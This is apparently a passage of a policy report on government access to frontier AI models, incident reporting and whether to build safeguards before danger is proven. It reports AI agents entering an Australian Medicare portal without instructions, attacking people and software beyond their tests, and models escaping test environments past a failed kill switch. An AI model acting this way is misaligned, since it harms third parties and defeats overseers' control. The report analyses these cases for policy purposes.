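A British law would only partly solve the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company could then keep its newest model off the British market, and Mythos 5.1 was not available there anyway. The White House could still ask an American company to refuse testing. A written agreement between the two governments on simultaneous testing would probably protect AISI's access better than a British law alone.

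### American agreements and a secret framework

The US government also depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models its testing centre could examine. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government had also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

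An executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to write a common framework for testing. Under it, companies may give the government a model up to 30 days before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a clause of the order stating that this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials finished the framework in early August and showed it to the participating companies, but did not publish it.

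Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property among the framework's expected contents, and notes that the order classifies the process for testing cyber capabilities. The thresholds that determine which models qualify are also classified, according to TNW. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review covers only closed models. The government can download an open-weight model like anyone else, but only after its release.

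The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, partly because attackers could learn from them what it fears most. This does not justify withholding the whole framework. A small developer that officials have not invited cannot find out whether its next model qualifies or how to prepare for a review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the government may be deciding who gets a head start. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), from the free-market Cato Institute, objects to the secrecy, so the complaint does not come only from people who want stricter rules.

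Companies may also have little freedom to refuse. The export controls of 12 June took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Less than two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request made before a launch. A company that has watched a competitor's products go offline has a strong reason to comply. The government gets cooperation this way, but companies don't know what it may ask for next, and another administration could ask for nothing.

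### The EU's legal powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documents that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission has adopted a regulation that sets out how this works.

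Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers that break the rules or refuse access face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

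The AI Office first used these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that they include leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

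Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that the office sent them on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". The earlier date is more likely to be correct, because 29 August fell on the weekend when Virkkunen wrote about the requests publicly. In EU law, a "simple request" is often one that a company may decline to answer. But Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines for ignoring an Article 91 request or giving misleading answers, so a company would take a considerable risk by treating these requests as optional.

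The Commission has had less time to develop its own testing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to examine the most advanced models and has been in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. Until it can run demanding tests itself, it will depend on outside experts and on documents the companies write.

The Commission's powers are also weaker before a release. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks if a model reaches the Act's computing threshold for "systemic risk", so officials may hear of a model while it is still in development. But the Act mainly governs models that companies place on the EU market. In September, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency Mythos 5 while keeping the newer Mythos 5.1 in the US. This shows how a company can cooperate with Europe and still withhold its latest model, though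 it did not test the Commission's powers, because the agency does not enforce the AI Act.

### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The company writes this summary itself, so it can't replace a test, but few other laws give officials this much information about unreleased systems.

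A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company covered by these duties, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, but usually long after a model's release.

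New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers less time to report incidents. Illinois has a law that also covers audits. A good audit can show officials whether a company followed its safety plan, which they cannot learn from the plan alone.

The table sets out what each government can rely on at each level of access.

| Level of access | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
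| Public product | Open to anyone | Open to anyone | Open to anyone |
| Model before release | Voluntary | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Early notice of the largest models; right of access uncertain |
| Safeguards off | Voluntary | Voluntary | Possible in an evaluation, though the Act does not name it |
| Recorded reasoning | Voluntary | Voluntary | Possible in an evaluation, though the Act does not name it |
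| Weights | Voluntary, unless published | Voluntary, unless published | The Act names source code but not weights |
| Internal models | Voluntary | Voluntary; risk summaries in California | Doubtful if the company never offers the model in the EU |

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly disclosed the breach on 23 September. Business Standard described it as one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency without instructions to do so.

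At least a month passed before the company noticed. The company then took 10 to 40 days to inform the government, depending on when in August it found out. During all that time, officials could not check what the agent had read or whether others could get in the same way.

Existing laws would probably have done little to speed this up. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and New York's limit will be 72 hours. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and an agent that reads health files may cause none of these. The report would also go to an office in California, not to the government whose system the agent had entered.

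The EU defines serious incidents more broadly, and its code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face attack. Australia had no comparable right to a report about Medicare.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not limit how long discovery takes. Neal Swaelens, who heads Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting must come with monitoring of agents as they run. His industry sells such monitoring, but the Medicare case supports him, since slow detection accounted for much of the delay.

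### Better incident and capability reports

Britain is preparing a broader duty. In October 2026, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Including near misses is sensible. In AISI's own incident in July, a software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. A rule that covered only harm would have excluded this attempt, though other developers could learn as much from it as from a successful attack.

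The government has yet to work out many details, including which companies the duty would cover. If it defines an incident too broadly, companies will send thousands of trivial reports and officials may miss the important ones. A workable rule might require an immediate report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, and a monthly summary of attempts that the company blocked. The developer should also have to tell the owner of the affected system directly, even if the owner is a foreign government.

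Reports on what a model can do could reach governments before anything goes wrong. If a developer found that an unreleased model could break into a common type of hospital software, a security agency could warn the manufacturer in time to fix it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Capability reports are useful only if one office is responsible for passing them to the people who can fix the weakness. A company might also avoid testing for abilities it would have to report, so governments still need their own tests.

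Congress may return to the subject. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that incident reporting and whistleblower protections could win large majorities in both parties. He also notes that Trump opposes binding AI rules and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### Protecting whistleblowers

An employee may know about a problem that no official has thought to ask about. California protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of its AI law. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The EU's general whistleblower rules now apply to breaches of the AI Act.

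These protections cost little and do not interfere with companies that follow the rules. But California's AI law might not have protected someone who saw the Medicare breach, because the danger was serious but not catastrophic. Protection should also cover people who reasonably believe that a company has misled a government or concealed a reportable incident. Even then, governments cannot depend on whistleblowers for regular information, because one employee sees only part of a company and speaking up may end their career.

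### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a government cannot enforce it in court, but companies have begun to act on it.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can access unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest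 reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

This is much deeper access than AISI is known to have. An evaluator who can question an engineer and then read the logs can catch mistakes that no test of the finished product would reveal. OpenAI says the assessors will also be able to look for failures that the company did not anticipate.

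However, the company chose the evaluators, and they report publicly instead of to a regulator. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. People who share an office with a company's staff and need its goodwill to continue may come to see problems as the company does. Bank supervision offers a partial remedy. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps its own examiners, who answer to the government, inside the largest national banks and rotates those in charge. AI evaluators could likewise serve fixed terms under a contract that the company cannot end over a finding it dislikes.

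### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about outsiders seeing their training methods, since a few well-chosen documents could save a competitor months of work. But governments already handle secrets of this kind when they assess medicines or supervise banks, and the AI Act binds officials and their experts to confidentiality. California also lets companies remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version. One improvement, suggested by Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment, would be to give the complete text to a public body with security clearance, so that somebody outside the company can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

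Leaks are a more serious objection, particularly for weights and for models with their safeguards off. Government testers make mistakes too, as AISI did in July when agents acted against people outside its test. The risk of a leak grows with the number of places that hold a copy, so testers should normally work on the developer's machines and take away only their results. Governments should also log what testers do. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies and so has more extensive access to frontier models than the US government. He offers no proof, but if he is right, keeping official testers out does little to protect those models.

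Reports and tests add little to the cost of a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the same requirements could burden a start-up. California's thresholds for computing power and revenue address this problem reasonably well. For a large developer, a delayed release can cost more than the tests, especially if a competitor launches first. Governments could reduce that cost by starting their tests while the developer is still running its own, and by committing to an end date for the review.

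## Should safeguards be prepared before the danger has been demonstrated?

Even a government with good testers and full access will often have to decide before the results are clear. In the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Uncertainty about the pace of AI makes this dilemma worse. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

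A government can prepare by writing an emergency plan, requiring companies to report incidents, or stopping the training of new models. An argument that easily justifies an emergency plan may be far too weak to justify stopping training.

### Lead time

A safeguard's lead time is the time needed to design, build and deploy it. Suppose a new defence for hospital networks has a lead time of 12 months, and hospitals will need it once AI agents can reliably carry out attacks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. Both numbers are invented for the example. The table applies AISI's two estimates of how fast AI's hacking abilities double.

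| Attack length the best model manages when work starts | Attack length when the defence is ready, doubling every 8 months | The same, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 hours | 7.6 hours | 16 hours |
| 8 hours | 23 hours | 47 hours |
| 16 hours | 45 hours | 94 hours |

At the faster rate, a government that waits until a model demonstrates the 16-hour attack won't have its defence ready until models can manage attacks almost six times as long. To be ready in time, it has to start when the best model can manage 2.7-hour attacks. In general, if attacks become dangerous at length *H*, the lead time is *L* and the doubling time is *d*, work has to begin by the time the best model reaches *H* / 2^(*L* / *d*). When *L* is much longer than *d*, officials have to start so early that a forecast is their only evidence of the danger.

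This calculation is about ability, and harm usually comes later because criminals have to get hold of a model, learn to use it and find a way to profit from it. If government testers see an ability six months before criminals can use it, a demonstration gives six months' warning, which covers half the lead time in the example.

Governments can also work faster in an emergency. Britain authorised a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But the developers drew on years of research into mRNA vaccines and related coronaviruses. The case suggests that a government can leave the last and most expensive steps until the danger is clear, if somebody has already done the groundwork.

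### Irreversible harm

Starting late matters most if the government cannot make up for it afterwards. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

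Much of his argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, so a government can find the data centres involved. Running the finished model takes only a few chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. A government that wanted to contain a dangerous model after its training would therefore have to monitor even small computer clusters.

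Better algorithms would weaken control over training as well. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, training one of equal ability in three years would take about 370 at the low end of that range and less than one at the high end.

Barnett wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require reports from developers and talk to rival powers. He does not ask them to halt AI now, but he advises them to act early because nobody can tell in advance where a point of no return lies.

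The possibility of passing a point of no return without noticing is a good reason for governments to find out where AI chips are. But it doesn't establish how much they should spend, because the same reasoning would have supported the same steps ten years ago. Barnett describes the costs as relatively small, which is plausible for an inventory of chips. He also suggests location tracking that owners cannot switch off and limits on direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing from large cloud companies instead. It is less obvious that the costs of these two measures would be small.

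### When the evidence comes with the harm

Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, thinks waiting for proof is hopeless and wants a pause in AI development now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He uses this rough figure to express that researchers have not settled several basic disputes about the future and safety of AI. He expects those disputes to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course.

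Irving gave more of his reasons in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. All the evidence that AI companies have about their models' behaviour comes from systems that people can still supervise reasonably well. Irving expects an abrupt change when models become much more capable than the people checking them, and nobody has data from beyond that point. He recalled Sparrow, a model that DeepMind trained around 2022 to answer factual questions without being racist. When the researchers also taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

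Irving's interviewer objected that more capable models might carry good behaviour over to new situations more reliably. He replied that Claude Fable had recently mistaken a question about Irving's rental contract for something like a cyberattack.

The two anecdotes illustrate why good behaviour on familiar tasks is weak evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They don't show that superintelligent AI will be dangerous, and Irving accepts that the companies' methods could work. His 50% figure is harder to defend, because disagreement among experts doesn't make an outcome 50% likely. He also has a professional interest in the problem, having co-founded Resolution, which researches how to keep superintelligent AI in line with human intentions. But even a much lower probability would justify a good deal of preparation.

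According to Tom Reed, who interviewed him, Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If Irving is right, safeguards that take longer than that to prepare will be late even if work starts now.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine launches before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine successes by themselves are compatible with a failure rate of up to 34% per launch. The example supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, because there was evidence of danger. Engineers had warned about the seals in cold weather, and managers overruled them. Officials who look only for past harm would miss evidence of this kind.

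Smaller failures can also give warning of larger ones. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that an apparently AI-aided attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in late 2026, after which Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could become significantly harmful. The attack did damage, but the government could still respond. Near misses such as AISI's incident in July did even less damage. For cyber-attacks, useful evidence therefore seems to come well before a catastrophe. Irving's argument is stronger for AI that deliberately evades human control, because such a system might behave well until it could succeed.

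### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case for expecting more time to prepare. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A laboratory advance changes little until someone turns it into a product and organisations learn to use it. A hospital, for example, must first retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to foresee most problems. They also expect companies to keep control of their systems, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be commercially useful.

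The economic record gives some support for waiting. The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) notes that productivity rose only long after electricity arrived, and that just 3.3% of the world's jobs are in the category most exposed to generative AI. It still concludes that uncertainty is a reason to prepare.

Slow adoption offers less protection if AI improves faster than it spreads. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from handling nine in ten office and professional jobs to clearly outperforming the best human minds in almost every field. That is shorter than his median estimate of how long human-level AI will take to spread. These are one writer's guesses. Even if adoption is slow, attackers can use AI against hospitals that haven't adopted it.

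Events in September 2026 partly tested the claim about control. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, reports that OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. In one case an automatic kill switch failed, and engineers needed more than two hours to stop the model by hand. Commercial pressure discourages companies from selling unreliable agents, but it protects less against what an agent does during testing or training, before customers can reject it.

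Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that make sense under several views of where AI is heading, because people disagree deeply about it. These include reducing the uncertainty and making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, since that concentrates power and fails once a copy gets out. Kapoor was a writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. They disagree strongly with Barnett about restricting AI but agree with him much more about finding out what is happening.

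### Irreversibility cuts both ways

Economists have studied decisions of this kind for half a century. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, because they can still develop it later but could not restore it once it was developed.

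Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of 60 if the valley behind it turns out to be ordinary and a net loss of 40 if it turns out to be precious, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth 10 on average. Waiting a year costs 5 in lost electricity but reveals which kind of valley it is, so the government can then build only if the valley is ordinary. Waiting is worth 25 on average (half of 60, minus 5), so it is the better choice even though building now would be profitable.

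The same calculation supports opposite policies, depending on which hard-to-reverse decision it is applied to. The developer should wait if the decision is to publish a powerful model's weights, which nobody can recall, but the government should wait if the decision is to create an expensive licensing system that it could not easily dismantle.

Unlike a death, a law can in principle be reversed, but rules can last far longer than their justification. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so it gave manufacturers little reason to develop quieter supersonic aircraft, and no president ordered its repeal for more than fifty years. Rules based on the computing power used to train AI models could also outlast their justification if computing power stops being a good guide to danger.

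Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous, and after a disaster some industries cannot go back to the old one. Society learns about the danger over time. It is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

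The case for waiting, whether to introduce safeguards or to adopt AI, depends on learning something in the meantime. If Irving is right, a few quiet years with today's AI may teach society little about much more capable systems. And if people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it, adopting it slowly also slows that learning. A government that decides to wait should therefore pay for research and testing that could change its mind.

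### Preparing for the wrong threat

Early safeguards can also prove unnecessary and cause harm. In 1976 the US government feared a deadly influenza pandemic after an outbreak at an army base, and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one additional case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government stopped the campaign.

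Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme for the US government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have made and stored the vaccine, then waited for signs that the virus was spreading before using it. A government can divide AI safeguards into similar stages, paying for a design and a trial before it commits to using them everywhere.

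AI plans can become outdated within a couple of years, as happened when ARIA cancelled part of its planned funding for Safeguarded AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials may put a safeguard in the wrong place. When someone asks a language model to write a polite email to a bank's customers, the request doesn't show whether it comes from the bank or a thief. An email provider is better placed to catch the fraud because it can see where the message comes from and how many people receive it. Such defences also work against criminals who don't use AI, so they keep some value if the forecast about AI was wrong.

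### Large firms and delayed benefits

Critics also worry that early rules would favor large companies. A reporting duty that costs $2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but 20% at a start-up with $10 million. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) describes suspicions that leading companies want rules that would entrench their dominance, and fears that badly designed rules would slow useful applications and drive research abroad.

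Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, raised this concern in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to let frontier companies coordinate on safety. Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate. His objection is strong against letting competitors agree on how fast to develop AI, but weaker against public rules that exempt small companies, as California's main duties do. Barnett's plan to limit chip sales to small buyers would be much harder to defend, since it would send more business to the largest cloud companies.

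Companies also gain when governments wait to regulate. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. His firm invests in technology companies that new rules might affect. Casper and colleagues criticise a well-known 2024 appeal for evidence-based AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Since companies can profit from both early and late rules, asking what a rule would do is more useful than asking who supports it.

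Delay can do permanent harm too. If AI helps to find a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a month, a six-month pause leads to 6,000 more deaths. The harm depends on how quickly the benefits would otherwise reach people. If hospitals take years to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a short delay to the newest model may do patients little harm, because hospitals are still learning to use older ones. The harm is greater if the delay pushes back adoption as a whole.

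### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but not to postpone a requirement that would produce better evidence.

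They list 15 measures of this kind, including a public AI institute, registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the UK had only its institute. The UK is now preparing an incident-reporting duty, which would add a second.

Their historical case is mixed. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. But scientists had strong evidence by then that smoking caused cancer, so the comparison shows how an industry can deny evidence and is less relevant to acting without it. The ozone layer is a better parallel. Chemists predicted in 1974 that gases used in spray cans would damage it, and the US banned them from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.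 The ban was fairly cheap because manufacturers had substitutes.

Many people who ask for strong evidence before strict rules now accept process regulation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed the state's frontier AI law, which mainly requires companies to publish and report information. Narayanan and 19 co-authors argued in a 2025 *Science* article that policy should speed up the production of evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers agree on, likewise recommends that policymakers get more evidence from frontier developers.

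The boundary between the two kinds of rule is not sharp, because a process rule that makes developers wait for an independent assessment before each release can delay a product as effectively as a ban. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. Reporting also doesn't prevent harm by itself. A company could accurately report that its model helps people make weapons and release it anyway, so the government needs a safeguard it can use when it receives such a report.

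### How much preparation is worth paying for?

We can combine these arguments in an illustrative rule, which does not come from any of the authors above. A government can build a safeguard early or wait for proof of danger. The rule uses five quantities:

- *C* is the cost of preparing the safeguard.
- *D* is the damage if the danger comes and no safeguard stops it.
- *p* is the chance that the danger comes within the lead time, while a government that waited would still be unprotected.
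- *q* is the chance that the safeguard fails.
- *r* is the chance that the safeguard is still needed later, if the danger has not come by then.

Preparing early costs *C*, plus an expected *pqD* because the safeguard may fail. Waiting costs an expected *pD*, plus (1 − *p*)*rC* for building the safeguard later. Ignoring later rework, preparing early is cheaper when:

(1 − *q*)*pD* > *C*[1 − (1 − *p*)*r*]

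With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = *r* = 0.5, the left side is 0.05*D* and the right side is 0.55*C*, so the government should prepare if the damage would be more than 11 times the cost. If it expected to rebuild half of any safeguard that was still needed later, the threshold would rise to 15.5 times the cost.

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Number changed | Range | Break-even damage, as a multiple of cost |
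|---|---|---|
| *p*, danger within the lead time | 1% to 30% | 101 down to 4.3 |
| *q*, safeguard fails | 10% to 90% | 6.1 up to 55 |
| *r*, still needed later | 10% to 90% | 18 down to 3.8 |

The break-even point depends most on the chance of danger, and the table covers roughly the range in dispute among people who are worried. Mekelberg, in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, cites a warning by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that there is a 10% chance AI could kill everyone within a decade. This is about 1% a year if spread evenly. Irving's 50%, spread over the two to ten years he considers decisive, is 7% to 29% a year.

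Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for AI risk altogether, because no past data exist to check them against. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* finds it unclear whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it is not. Better evidence about the probability could persuade only those who think the risk is negligible.

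People disagree even more about the damage. Mekelberg notes that someone who leaves an umbrella at home when there is a 10% chance of rain would not treat a 10% chance of extinction the same way. Estimates of the damage can differ widely even for smaller disasters. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports an MIT survey in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe before 2030 above 10% in 18 of 24 categories of AI risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so a million deaths would amount to about $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold. Of the disputed numbers, *D* can therefore change the decision most, followed by *p*.

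How much these disputes matter depends on the price of the safeguard. For a disaster costing $100 billion, with *q* and *r* still at 0.5, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Cost of the safeguard | Chance of danger needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 11% |
| $50 billion | 100% |

If one official puts the chance of disaster at 1% and another puts it at 30%, both should pay for the $100 million safeguard. They would disagree about the $10 billion one, and neither should buy the most expensive one unless they expect a larger disaster.

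A pause in AI development would be one of the most expensive safeguards, and it could easily fail if only one country or company adopted it. Irving thinks it would be hard for anybody to slow down alone, although he believes an agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough. If a pause by one country had a 90% chance of failing, the damage would have to be 55 times the cost to justify the pause, with *p* at 10% and *r* at 50%. Such a pause would be worth less than $2 billion to prevent a $100 billion disaster. It would be worth vastly more to prevent human extinction, but even then an agreement that cut the chance of failure to 50% would make it five times as effective.

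## What can be prepared in advance, and what has been?

A pause is hard to justify without some agreement on the chance of disaster, but governments can take more modest steps that depend much less on a forecast. They can decide now what they will do if a test gives a certain result. They can use the months between a new ability's first appearance and its arrival in models that anyone can download to prepare for it. They can also fix weaknesses that criminals already exploit without AI.

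### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment specifies a level of ability, a test that detects it and a safeguard that is required once a model reaches it. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set such thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Several companies added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 because of commitments of this kind.

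OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 edition, a model has "High" cyber ability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It has "Critical" ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, when it could already do harm from inside the company.

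OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full functions.

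The commitment affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and judged its own safeguards good enough for release. AISI also tested Astra but had no power to delay the launch. The restrictions dealt with only part of the danger, because limiting who can use the cyber functions protects against criminals but doesn't stop Astra from attacking software that nobody asked it to attack, as it did in AISI's simulations. OpenAI's first Critical model also came less than seven months after its first High one, so a government that needed a year to build defences would have been late even if it had started at the High threshold.

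### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. A revised policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for this change is that the public may be no safer if one company stops and a less careful competitor carries on. However, companies are under the most pressure to cut corners when their competitors are close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue.

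Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company still halted external cyber evaluations that summer and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but a hospital or a ministry can't plan around a decision that the company is free to change next time.

### What a government version would need

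A government could remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge by binding its competitors as well. California's AI law does this in part by requiring large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so a company that ignores its own threshold may be breaking the law. But a company may change its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it could still do what Anthropic did in February.

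The government would also have to define the test precisely. A threshold such as "all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks" would have to specify a computing budget, because GPT-5.5 reliably met it only after AISI removed its usual computing limit.

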